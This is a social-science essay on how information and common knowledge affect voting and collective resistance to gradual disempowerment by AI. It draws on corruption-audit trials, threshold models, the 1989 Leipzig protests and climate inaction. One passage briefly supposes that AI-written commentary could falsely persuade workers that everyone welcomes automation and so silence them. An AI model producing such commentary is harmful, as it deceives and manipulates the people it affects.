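The best-known evidence that information changes votes comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about ten days. It posted a summary of their findings online and gave it to the media. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared first-term mayors in 373 municipalities whose audits were released before the 2004 elections with those whose audits were released afterward. Both groups had similar records of corruption, but only voters in the first group knew about it when they voted.

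On average, the audits had no significant effect on mayors' chances of reelection, because they helped some mayors and hurt others. Publishing a report before the election cut a mayor's chance of reelection by 7 percentage points if auditors had found two violations involving corruption, and by almost 14 if they had found three. In towns with a local radio station, a report of two violations cut the mayor's chance by 11 points, while a clean report raised it by 17. As in Mexico, voters seem to have expected some corruption and judged the news against that expectation.

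The lottery decided when each town was audited, but not how corrupt the town was or whether it had a radio station, so the radio result could partly reflect other differences between towns. The estimates barely changed when Ferraz and Finan controlled for education, population, political competition and several other factors.

Audits moved votes in 2004, but similar facts had no effect in Metaketa's Brazilian trial. Part of the difference is probably due to who used the information. In the small city of Viçosa, the mayor's challenger printed pamphlets about the audit, showed the findings on a large screen downtown and won by 200 votes. Opposition parties wanted the information to do damage and already had an organization for spreading it, advantages that a nonpartisan leaflet campaign lacks.

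### Does it matter how many others hear?

The Metaketa teams could also test variations of their own, and the Benin team studied why a voter might ignore news she believed. Adida, Gottlieb and colleagues (2017) note in *Breaking the Clientelistic Voting Equilibrium* that many Beninese voters care less about a legislator's work in the capital than about whether he brings their village a school or a water pump. Politicians can see how each village voted and reward or neglect it accordingly. A village that is alone in backing a diligent lawmaker may therefore lose out, even if its residents agree that he is the better candidate.

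The team made videos about legislators' attendance and activity. Some versions added a civics message that explained why this work affected ordinary people, with examples such as an anti-graft law and a stalled health insurance plan. In each of 15 districts, 12 villages received a video, and residents heard that other villages were getting one too. In each of another 15 districts, only one village received a video, and its residents knew theirs was the only one.

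When the news about a legislator was good, the civics version raised his party's vote by 4.3 percentage points in districts with many participating villages but lowered it by 14 points in villages that participated alone. Without the civics message, good news did not help even when many villages heard it. Bad news hurt only the very worst performers, and that result was statistically weak.

The loss of 14 points surprised the researchers. They think voters took "works hard in parliament" to mean "has no time for us". Interviews support this, and one legislator admitted that he was risking his seat by concentrating on lawmaking. But the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the result, which rests on fewer than 15 villages. The gain of 4.3 points is more believable.

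Showing the video at a public screening worked no better than showing it on a phone at home, perhaps because news travels quickly within a village anyway. Dunning and colleagues pooled the three trials that tried public settings and did find a large effect of good news, but one trial accounted for most of it.

In *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues describe a much larger test, run in Mexico before the 2018 municipal elections. They worked with a nonprofit that used 26-second Facebook ads to tell citizens how much municipal spending federal auditors had found irregular. They randomly assigned 128 municipalities to have none, 20% or 80% of the electorate targeted. They divided each municipality into similar-sized areas and targeted one in every five at the 20% level and four in every five at the 80% level. This let them see what happened in an area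 that got no ads but was surrounded by areas that did.

The table shows the change in vote share for incumbent parties whose mayors had few or no irregularities, compared with municipalities that got no ads.

| Share of the electorate targeted | Areas that got the ads | Neighboring areas that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2 to 3 points | close to zero |
| 80% | +7 to 8 points | almost as large as in areas with ads |

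People in both kinds of municipality saw the ads about equally often, so the difference must come from how many others were seeing them. Only about 15% of adults in targeted areas watched even three seconds of an ad. For those people alone to produce a gain of 7 points, nearly half of them would have had to switch their votes, which is implausible for a Facebook ad. Most of the effect probably came from conversation and from voters' sense of what others would do. The effect was larger in municipalities where more residents were Facebook friends with one another, and the researchers found no sign that newspapers or politicians had reacted. *Information Provision, Voter Coordination, and Electoral Accountability*, by Arias, Balán and colleagues, also found evidence in Mexico that well-connected networks help voters coordinate their response to such news.

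Enríquez and colleagues think reach explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies, since studies of mass-media campaigns tended to find effects and studies of small campaigns tended not to. They estimate that even the wide version of the Benin campaign directly reached only about 4.5% of people. Their explanation is the best available, and it suggests that collective epistemic capacity depends heavily on informing many people together. But the effects in Mexico are large for such a light campaign, and another team should repeat the experiment before anyone bases plans on them.

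The ads also rewarded clean mayors without significantly punishing the others. This makes the result less useful to people worried about losing power, who need voters to stop something. An experiment in India was more encouraging. George, Neggers and Gupta (2026), in *Learning, Salience, and Voting*, told voters which candidates faced criminal charges. Those candidates lost votes, especially if they faced many or serious charges, and clean candidates gained votes. A second experiment replicated this and found that voters formed more accurate beliefs and thought less of the accused candidates, the step that failed in Metaketa I. A criminal charge may be easier to judge than an audit finding about municipal accounts.

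### When bad news keeps people at home

Information can also discourage people. In *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?*, Chong, De La O and colleagues (2015) delivered flyers to every household in selected Mexican voting precincts a week before the 2009 municipal elections. Some flyers showed what percentage of a fund for local services the mayor had spent corruptly. Others reported only how much of the fund he had spent, or how much had gone to poor areas, to account for any effect of simply receiving a flyer.

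The corruption flyers reduced turnout by 2.5%. The incumbent's party and its challengers both lost votes, by about the same proportion of registered voters. The damage was greater where the flyer revealed more corruption and where the challengers were local congressmen, who belonged to one of the most discredited professions in Mexican politics. Many voters apparently concluded that all the candidates were crooks, so there was no point in choosing between them.

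Metaketa I does not confirm this, since bad news there raised turnout, if it had any effect. The flyers on corruption went to only 150 of the 2,360 precincts in their study, so residents had little reason to think that the rest of the municipality was learning the same thing. Perhaps bad news mobilizes people who expect others to act on it too and discourages those who don't. EGAP offers another possible explanation from the later Mexican trial, in which extreme findings raised turnout and unsurprising ones lowered it.

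A campaign to tell people that they are losing influence could backfire if it offers them no way to respond. Enns had a similar concern about voters who read that they have no say. For example, a freight company's drivers might read a well-documented report on their declining bargaining power and then skip the next union meeting.

### Saying and doing

People say they would react to bad news about politicians much more strongly than they do. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) combined experiments on whether voters punish corrupt politicians. In survey experiments, which usually describe a candidate and ask people how they would vote, information about corruption lowered the candidate's vote share by about 32 percentage points. In field experiments around real elections, it did not lower vote share on average.

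Survey experiments may overstate how much voters punish corruption, because respondents give up nothing by saying they would reject a corrupt politician, and the answer makes a good impression on the interviewer. A real voter may know that the politician paved her road and that his opponent belongs to a party she strongly dislikes. But field experiments probably understate the effect of information, because many of the people they count as informed threw the flyer away or never got it. Incerti therefore warns against treating either the survey or the field estimate as the true effect. An average of zero can also hide real effects in opposite directions, as it did in Brazil before Ferraz and Finan separated clean mayors from corrupt ones.

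Because of this gap, we should be suspicious of any survey in which people promise to vote against a politician who hands decisions to machines. They may sincerely object, but their answers are a poor guide to how they will vote.

### Citizens who monitor their clinics

Information might have more effect in clinics and schools than in elections, because their users can complain the next week, while voters can act on what they know only every few years.

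*Power to the People* (2009), by Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson, reports a trial covering 50 rural health clinics in Uganda. Local organizations gave residents near half of the clinics a report card on their clinic's performance and helped them discuss it. The organizations met separately with the staff, then brought both groups together to agree on a plan that residents would monitor. A year after these few days of meetings, deaths among children under five were about a third lower than near the other clinics, and people used the clinics about 20% more.

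In a 2017 follow-up with Damien de Walque, they reported that the gains had lasted. They also reported that a cheaper version, which held the meetings in other communities without the performance data, had no measurable effect. This is some of the best evidence that organizing needs information to work. It doesn't show whether information works without organizing, because no community got the report card without the meetings.

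Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later ran a similar program with 376 clinics and more than 14,000 households. In *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), they report modest improvements in the quality of treatment and in patients' satisfaction, but no effect on child deaths or on how much people used the clinics. Residents didn't monitor the staff more than before, so citizen pressure probably didn't cause the improvements. Child mortality in Uganda had fallen a great deal between the two trials, which left less room for improvement. Still, the second trial deserves more weight because it was more than seven times as large.

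Government audits have sometimes worked better than public scrutiny. Ferraz and Finan mention Benjamin Olken's experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, where central government audits controlled corruption in construction projects better than having residents monitor the work.

The political scientist Jonathan Fox offers an explanation for this mixed record in *Social Accountability* (2015), a review of such programs. He argues that citizens' voice needs "teeth", and that the disappointing results come mainly from *tactical* programs. These use a single tool, usually information, and work only with citizens, on the assumption that citizens will then organize and officials will listen. *Strategic* programs combine several tools, make it safer for people to act together, and strengthen the parts of government that can respond to complaints or punish misconduct.

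By this standard, the shared part of Metaketa I was tactical. The Brazilian audits were closer to strategic, because the reports went to prosecutors, local legislators and the press as well as to voters. The distinction explains the pattern well, but it is hard to test. A strategic program changes so many things at once that nobody can tell which ones mattered, and people may be tempted to call a program strategic only after it succeeds. Even so, Fox's argument is a reason to build knowledge and power together rather than only spread information.

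### From a single vote to a slow loss

These trials tested information under easier conditions than gradual disempowerment would present. Voters learned about a particular politician just before they could vote him out. Someone who learns that her influence over the economy is shrinking has no such obvious target, and she can't vote out the company responsible. If evidence that a mayor stole money often fails to change votes, information about a diffuse trend will probably have even less effect.

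A slow loss also interferes with the comparisons that make news informative. In most of the trials, voters learned how their politician compared with others, but if every town hands its decisions to machines at about the same rate, no town looks worse than the rest. Voters also judge news against what they expect, and in a slow decline their expectations fall along with the facts. If a town council lets software take over another 4% of its decisions every year, each annual report shows residents a change of only four points, and none shows the 40-point change over ten years. A report that compared each year with the starting point would give voters a much better chance of reacting.

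In other respects, the trials may understate the effect of informing voters. Almost all of them delivered a single message a few weeks before an election. People usually come to see a social problem through years of news coverage, argument and personal experience, and a trial that ends on election day can't measure that gradual change. The country also matters, because much of AI policy will be made in places like Germany and the United States, where most voters don't face the risk that a Beninese villager does when she fears losing her water pump.

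Researchers could test this by applying the Mexican design to a slow change. They could randomly vary what share of a town's residents learn how many public decisions software now makes, and whether they hear it once or every year through two elections. In half of the towns, a local group would also offer residents a way to act on the news. Researchers would then look for changes in election returns, attendance at council meetings and the council's rules. If repeated news that reached most of a town had no effect without the group, raising awareness alone would look like a poor first step against disempowerment. If it worked without the group, the null result of Metaketa I would probably reflect the use of leaflets more than how voters respond to information.

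## Why private knowledge is not enough for collective action

In Mexico, Facebook ads about local spending moved far more votes where they reached most of the electorate, probably in part because voters expected others to respond too. Expectations matter even more when acting alone is dangerous. Suppose every driver at the freight company has read the same accurate report on the software that will replace them, and each would strike if enough others did. The company fires anyone who walks out alone. The drivers don't know that their coworkers are also willing to strike, so each waits for a sign that the others will join, and nobody walks out.

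A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If the report arrives in a hundred separate envelopes, each driver knows its contents but can't be sure who else has opened it. If someone reads it aloud in a full canteen, each driver knows that the others heard it and that they saw him hear it. Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* explains public ceremonies as a way to create common knowledge, since people at a parade can see that everyone else is watching too. The public declarations in Tostan's villages may have worked similarly.

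People also engage in *preference falsification*, publicly stating views they don't privately hold because of social or political pressure. A driver with a mortgage may praise the new software in front of his supervisor despite his doubts. If most of his colleagues do the same, the result is *pluralistic ignorance*, where most people misjudge what most others think. Each driver then believes he is the only one with doubts.

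### How one person can stop a strike

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) worked out what happens when each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will. He mostly wrote about riots but suggested that the same reasoning applies to strikes and voting.

Suppose the company has 100 drivers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The driver with a threshold of 0 walks out alone. That is enough for the driver with a threshold of 1 to join, and those two are enough for the driver with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the driver with a threshold of 1 is replaced by another with a threshold of 2, only one driver walks out, because everyone else is waiting for at least one more to join.

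The average threshold is 49.50 in one workforce and 49.51 in the other, so even a survey that every driver answered honestly would make them look the same. Granovetter warns against inferring what people want from what they do together. A reporter would probably make that mistake, describing one workforce as militant and the other as contented except for a single troublemaker.

The same thing can happen with less artificial numbers. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much the thresholds differ, is below about 12.2, no more than about six people act. Once it passes that point, nearly everyone acts, although the average hasn't changed. Chance also affects the outcome. Granovetter imagined a city where each threshold from 0 to 99 belongs to 1% of residents and crowds of 100 form at random. More than half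 of these crowds would produce one rioter or none.

Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to who is in the group. The strike that stopped at one driver would restart if any second driver walked out on a whim, because both drivers with a threshold of 2 would then join. If each of the 99 waiting drivers had a 1% chance of walking out this way, the strike would restart 63% of the time. The one-person example therefore exaggerates how fragile collective action is. Average opinion is still a poor guide to whether people will act, because it leaves out how much they differ and what they can see of one another.

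### Why 1989 surprised everyone

Lukes found almost no believers in communism when he visited Eastern Europe, yet the communist governments there seemed secure until they fell within months of one another. In April 1989, the economist Timur Kuran had published an explanation of such surprises, *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989). He argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which makes the government appear unshakeable. If a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger, a few more people speak up, which makes it look larger still, and the government's support can collapse.

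In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied this theory to the revolutions of 1989. He argued that East Europeans, by hiding their dislike of their governments, had "misled everyone, including themselves" about whether an uprising could succeed. This is compatible with what Lukes saw, since people may have known that their neighbors were cynical without knowing how many would take a risk once others did. The authorities also kept poll results to themselves. Every issue of Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion reminded researchers not to share it, even with friends and acquaintances.

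Kuran predicted that revolutions would keep surprising people. The difficulty with his theory is that people in a quiet country could be either frightened or content, and it is hard to tell which in advance. After a revolution, almost any earlier silence can look like preference falsification, in which people hide their real views under social pressure.

### The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig

East Germany is the best-documented case. In June 1953, the state violently suppressed a revolt of 500,000 people, and mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years. On Monday, September 25, 1989, police blocked the roads to the market after a service at Leipzig's crowded St. Nicholas Church. *September 25, 1989*, an account by Leipzig's Museum in der Runden Ecke, describes how the crowd went another way, joined people waiting in the side streets and marched along the city's ring road.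 About 5,000 people took part, and the police, apparently surprised, did not intervene.

A week later there were 20,000 demonstrators, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke. The demonstrations peaked on November 6, with more than 300,000 people according to Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, and up to 500,000 according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *November 6, 1989*. The Berlin Wall fell three days later, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

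The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied 42 of these Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), she interprets them as an *informational cascade*, in which people learn from what others do and act on what they learn. A bystander who sees an unexpectedly large march concludes that the regime is worse than she had thought and may join the next one. In Lohmann's theory, the effect depends on how far turnout exceeds expectations. Marchers with moderate views are especially persuasive, because observers learn little from people who would have protested anyway. The demonstrations slowly died out once they had exposed the regime and had less left to reveal.

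In Granovetter's account, people may join simply because they feel safer in a larger crowd, while in Lohmann's they also change their minds about the government. Both probably happened in Leipzig, and turnout figures alone can't distinguish between them.

In a 1997 article, Lohmann used a small model to show that expectations can matter even when nobody's opinion changes. Ten people would each gain 1 from toppling a regime, and at least three must take part for it to fall. Each person privately knows how much she would lose by taking part, an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She joins if her chance of being decisive is greater than that loss. The model has three possible outcomes, and in each one people's expectations about what others will do prove correct. The last column is derived from Lohmann's figures.

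| What people expect of one another | Chance that each person takes part | Chance that the revolt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will take part | 0% | 0% |
| Very few will | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| A fair number will | 28% | 57% |

The people in all three rows have the same grievances and face the same range of risks. If they expect nobody to act, nobody does, which confirms their expectation.

In East Germany, the state's response mattered as well as people's expectations. Half a million people showed their discontent publicly in 1953 and lost. On October 9, 1989, thousands gathered in Leipzig again, and neither the government nor the army tried to crack down. If they had, people might have learned to stay home for another generation. Supporters of putting power first can therefore say that the marchers won because the state didn't use its force.

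People who want to build knowledge and organization together can also cite Leipzig as evidence. Opp, Voss and Gern's *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995) stresses that no group organized the gathering on October 9. But a Berliner Zeitung article (2025) about a study of East German churches describes how churches had given dissidents somewhere to meet and pastors led the Monday demonstrations. Both accounts could be right, because prayers were held every Monday and people knew when and where to find one another without anyone calling a protest.

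Much of what we know about the participants' thinking comes from later interviews. Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Lohmann objects that by then everyone knew the protests had succeeded, so hindsight could have influenced their answers. Experiments avoid this problem by measuring people's beliefs before they act.

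### Saudi men who misjudged their neighbors

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men attended sessions of 30 people from the same area, and the average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid for accurate guesses about how the others had answered, yet about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

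The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number for their session. All the men then chose between an online gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching app. Three to five months later, the researchers called the men to ask what their wives had done since. In a separate trial, a survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job that they could do from home or, for 20% more pay, in a shopping mall. Before making the offer, it told a random group of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

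| Outcome | Without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the app | 23% | +9 points |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 6% | +10 points |
| Wife had an interview for such a job | 1% | +5 points |
| Woman chose the job in the mall | 18% | +15 points |
| Woman turned up for the job in the mall | 15% | +11 points |

The increase in sign-ups came from men who had underestimated their neighbors' support. The first trial was too small to show whether more wives got jobs. The men's support seems to have been sincere, since the national level was nearly the same when measured with a method that concealed individual answers. Men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives misjudged others' opinions only slightly, while those who rarely did were far off.

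This is strong evidence that neighbors can badly misread one another and that a single true number can change what they do. But a Saudi husband could sign his wife up alone. He needed to know only that other men wouldn't disapprove, not that they would do the same, so Bursztyn and colleagues didn't have to create common knowledge. A driver who learns that 87% of his coworkers secretly dislike the software still can't stop the trucks alone. The correction also encouraged men only because most of them did agree. If most drivers didn't object to the software, publishing that fact would discourage the few who did.

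### When people stay home because others are going

A protest needs a crowd. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues studied 1,234 university students in Hong Kong, where a pro-democracy march took place every July 1. A week before the 2016 march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and paid them for accurate guesses about one another's plans. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students that 17% of the study's participants planned to go, which was more than some had guessed and less than others had. The numbers of marchers in the table are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

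| Student's earlier guess | Effect of being told on expected student turnout | Marched without being told | Marched after being told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | +4.5 points | 3.5% (10 of 288) | 1.4% (8 of 585) |
| Above 17% | −9.5 points | 0.9% (1 of 113) | 7.3% (18 of 248) |

Students who learned that more of their classmates planned to march than they had expected became less likely to go, and those who learned that fewer planned to became more likely to go. This is the opposite of what Granovetter's model predicts. The drop in the first group is only weakly significant, while the increase in the second is much firmer. The students reported their own attendance, but they had also admitted to more sensitive things, such as supporting independence for Hong Kong. A bigger worry is that only 37 students marched, so the result depends on very few people's choices.

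Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. Students may have seen less need to go if many others were going. They also thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown. And some may have wanted to show their friends how committed they were, which is easier in a small crowd.

Lohmann's model shows how the first of these reasons can work. If each of the other nine people has a 5% chance of joining the revolt, the tenth has a 6% chance of deciding whether it succeeds. That rises to 31% if the others each have a 22% chance of joining, but falls to 16% if they each have a 40% chance, because they will probably succeed without her. So expecting more people to join encourages each person up to a point and then discourages them.

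Cantoni and colleagues think Granovetter's pattern is more likely in a single uprising that will either topple a regime or fail. Where all protest is illegal, as it was in much of Eastern Europe before 1989, people expect a crackdown whatever the turnout, and a bigger crowd makes each of them safer. The Hong Kong march was a legal, yearly event in a long campaign. Resistance to gradual disempowerment in a democracy would probably resemble the Hong Kong march more than the Leipzig protests. Organizers who announce that most people already agree with them might therefore persuade some supporters that nobody needs their help.

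### Visible agreement as the target

These findings change what supporters of putting perception first should aim for. Their position can stand, because collective epistemic capacity already includes telling other people about a threat. But a campaign that explains AI to everyone may achieve very little if each person still feels alone in their concern. Published polls, public pledges and open meetings might do more than another accurate report. These measures are also fairly cheap in a free country, which fits Hadshar's view that epistemic interventions are tractable.

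The Chinese government, too, seems to worry about visible agreement. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) summarized their finding in their title, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. If the government thought private discontent was the main danger, it would probably censor criticism as well.

People in open societies may find it easier to see that others agree with them. The Monkey Cage's *Information Cascades and the Iranian Protests* (2009) argued that even Iran was less vulnerable to a cascade than East Germany, because it had some reformist newspapers and a freer civil society, so people already had some idea what others thought. Public screenings added nothing in the Benin trial, perhaps for the same reason. But people can still misjudge one another's views where speech is free. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research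 showing that in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white people supported segregation, and people today misjudge support for climate action.

The same mechanism can help people who want to seize power. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* treats military coups as coordination games, in which each officer wants to be on the side the others join. Plotters who take over a radio station and announce that they have won may therefore win, if enough officers think their colleagues believe the announcement. Something similar could happen more slowly at the freight company. If AI-written commentary convinced the drivers that everyone else in town welcomed automation, those who objected would start to keep quiet, and their silence would make the false impression more convincing.

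A group can also act together for a bad reason. In the workforce where only one driver walked out, a false rumor that 30 had already done so would lead everyone with a threshold of 30 or less to walk out, followed by the driver with a threshold of 31, and eventually all 100. The strike would be just as large if the report on the software had been wrong. Visible agreement makes a group more powerful but not better informed, so people still need accurate facts about the threat itself.

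### Does a slow loss offer a moment to act?

People who want to act together need to settle on a time and place. A *focal event*, such as a stolen election or a massacre, is an occasion on which each person expects the others to act. Gradual disempowerment might never produce one, because each new piece of software takes over only a little more than the last.

It may not need a dramatic event, though. East Germans had lived with most of their grievances for decades, and in Leipzig a weekly church service gave them an occasion to protest. In Hong Kong, an estimated half a million people joined the anniversary march on July 1, 2003, and the government withdrew a security bill that many saw as a threat to their rights. The drivers could choose the day their contract comes up for renewal, or the publication of a yearly report on how many jobs the company has automated. But a date isn't enough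 by itself, since Leipzig's churchgoers had prayed for peace on earlier Mondays without starting a mass movement.

A slow loss can also damage the chain of people that a strike depends on. Suppose the company lays off five of its 100 drivers at random, and the rest keep the same thresholds, counted in numbers of strikers. The strike would stop at the first gap left by a missing driver. On average, only about 16 of the remaining 95 drivers would join, instead of all 100. Macy and Evtushenko's finding suggests that some drivers would join on impulse before their thresholds were met, so the real damage would probably be smaller. A company that knew its staff well could do more harm by choosing whom to dismiss.

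Layoffs might also raise the thresholds of those who remain. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to be more reluctant to strike than teachers with it, and a driver whom software could replace next month is in a similar position. If every driver's threshold rose by one, nobody would be willing to start, even though a survey would show no change in their opinion of the software. Visible agreement therefore helps most while people still feel secure enough to act on it, which is another reason not to wait until the loss is obvious.

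Researchers could test all this in workplaces that are about to adopt AI systems. Workers at some sites would get only the facts about the software. At a second group of sites, each worker would also get a private message saying how many colleagues had objections, and at a third group, someone would announce the same number at a meeting of the whole staff. The researchers would then count who joined an action that needs many people, such as refusing overtime, and repeat the test over a year or more. If the announcement brought out more people than the private messages, the workers had lacked common knowledge. If the two worked equally well, correcting private mistakes would be enough, as it was in Riyadh. If participation fell after workers learned how many others objected, that would point to the Hong Kong problem. And if workers knew that they all agreed but still did nothing, the researchers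 should ask how the company could retaliate against them.

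## Climate change: wide awareness, slow action

Climate change is the closest thing to a real test of what happens when most people know about a slow harm and want it stopped. It builds over decades, no single year looks decisive, and scientists have warned the public about it since the 1980s. If knowing and caring were enough, governments should by now have responded on roughly the scale of the problem.

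In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about global warming. Of those surveyed, 89% said their national government should do more about it, and 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight it. On average, respondents guessed that 43 out of 100 other people in their country would give that much. Our World in Data notes that people in every country surveyed underestimated how many others would give.

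In a separate American sample, people who said they would give 1% of their income also donated 43% more to a climate charity when researchers gave them real money to divide. Survey answers can still overstate what people will do. Saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to giving, and voters punish corrupt politicians far less often than they say they will. Willingness was lower in rich countries, which tend to emit the most. It averaged 62% in the richest fifth of countries and 78% in the poorest fifth.

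### What governments have done so far

Each year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what countries have pledged with what their shared goals require. Desdemona Despair's blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the summary of the latest edition, from October 2026. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases, about the same as the year before. The table shows cuts relative to the 2025 level.

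| Path | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries keep their current pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Warming probably peaks at or below 1.9°C | 11% | 24% |
| Warming probably peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and may return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

The pledges for 2035 therefore amount to between a quarter and a third of the cut required by the most ambitious path. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the world is heading for 2.8°C of warming by 2100 on current policies, and 2.6°C if countries meet their latest pledges. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C.

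Delay has also made warming harder to limit. If countries had started in 2019, they could have stayed within about 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit by cutting emissions 5% a year until 2030. Now they would have to cut 5.7% a year until 2035, and would still overshoot the limit by more. Similarly, the longer people wait to counter a disempowerment spiral, the more power they need to do so.

### Are countries waiting for one another?

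Economists usually blame *free riding* for slow action on climate change, with each country leaving the expensive work to others. For example, 50 identical countries might each be able to spend $100 billion on emissions cuts that prevent $300 billion of damage, spread evenly over all 50. Each country's own cuts would then save it only $6 billion. If every country spends, each ends up $200 billion better off. But a country that spends nothing while the others spend ends up $294 billion better off, so each is tempted to hold back.

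The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that little evidence supports this account. If it were right, governments should act when others act and stop when others stop. Aklin and Mildenberger find that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty discourages free riding. For example, the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty of the time.

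More recent figures also support this. According to UNEP, 63 countries reduced their emissions over the past decade even though 124 others increased theirs by four times as much in total. Tandon and Keating (2025, *UNEP*) report that lower emissions elsewhere would probably outweigh the effect of American policy reversals. Emissions can fall for reasons other than policy, such as a weak economy or cheap solar panels, so this is only indirect evidence. Free riding may still explain why the countries that act don't do more.

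### Who pays within each country

Aklin and Mildenberger think the more important conflict is within countries, between people who would lose from climate policy and people who would gain. Suppose closing a coal mine costs 1,000 miners $50,000 a year each and saves a million other people $100 a year each. The gains are twice the losses, but the miners will fight to keep their livelihoods, while hardly anyone will go to a public meeting to save $100 a year.

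In *Carbon Captured* (2020), Mildenberger adds that polluting industries often influence both sides of politics, through their owners in parties of the right and their unions in parties of the left. Opposition can also come from ordinary consumers. In 2018 the French government abandoned a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests by the "yellow vests", many of whom depended on their cars.

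Companies with a lot to lose have fought climate policy by creating doubt about the science and by lobbying. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found that most of the projections Exxon's own scientists made between 1977 and 2003 accurately predicted later warming. During some of those years, the company publicly stressed how uncertain such projections were. Meng and Rode (2019) estimate that lobbying over a 2009 American bill to limit emissions lowered its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. The bill passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

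This is good evidence that incumbents tried to stop climate policy, and fair evidence that they sometimes succeeded. It doesn't support the strongest version of the claim, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement, quoted in Eos, that fossil fuel interests' deception and obstruction are "directly responsible" for the present situation, along with inadequate action by rich countries. The Union is an advocacy group, and a 13-point effect is much weaker than a veto. Manufactured doubt also hasn't convinced most people, since 89% of them are asking for more action. It may have worked by giving a few legislators an excuse, which takes much less persuasion.

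### Caring about many other things more

People can also sincerely want climate action but want other things more. In a January 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 37% of Americans said addressing climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress, which put it 17th out of 21 issues. Someone who ranks an issue 17th will rarely change parties over it. Politicians can therefore safely disappoint a majority that wants climate action but gives it low priority, whether or not Gilens and Page are right that ordinary Americans have little influence.

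The other domestic causes of slow action have more effect because the public gives climate change low priority. A mining union or an oil company can block a bill without overcoming public opposition if most people aren't paying attention. In 2018, voters in Washington State rejected a fee on carbon emissions by about 57% to 43%, after a $31 million campaign against it funded mostly by oil companies. The campaign probably contributed to the result, as did the prospect of paying more for gasoline.

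This combination of an intense minority and a mildly concerned majority fits the record better than free riding does. It is awkward for people who put perception first, since most citizens already know about climate change, and for people who put power first, since in democracies this majority could still vote a government out but mostly votes on other issues.

### What happens when people learn that others agree

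The underestimates in the Gallup survey suggest another explanation for the slow action: pluralistic ignorance. People who think they are in the minority may stay quiet, and legislators who hear nothing may assume that nobody cares. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022) found that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, while the average guess was between 37% and 43%. The paper suggests that this misperception could help explain why the United States went so long without a major national climate policy.

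In the Gallup data, a person who thinks one more percentage point of the population would contribute is 0.46 points more likely to contribute. If beliefs about others cause people's own willingness, correcting the full 26-point error might raise willingness by 12 points, from 69% to 81%. But generous people may simply assume that others are like them, in which case correcting their beliefs would not change their willingness.

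An experiment in 11 countries gives some support to this less hopeful reading. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) asked 3,653 people what percentage of their fellow citizens accepted that humans were at least partly causing climate change. The average guess was too low in every country, by 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the participants the true figure for their country, which ranged from 71% to 88%.

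Among people who accepted human-caused climate change, learning the true figure made no difference to their willingness to change how they lived or to their support for government action. It also didn't make them more confident that their country's citizens could prevent the damage together. They became very slightly more willing to share their opinion with strangers, though this result is uncertain. In a follow-up in Brazil, people who saw the message gave estimates about 11 points higher than people who didn't, so the message probably didn't fail because people ignored it.

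An American experiment had more success. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2022) reports that telling people the true share of Americans who were trying to fight global warming, or who thought people should, raised donations to a climate charity and support for climate policies, especially among those who doubted the threat. Geiger and colleagues told people only what others believed, and learning that a neighbor accepts the science is a weaker reason to act than learning that he is already doing something.

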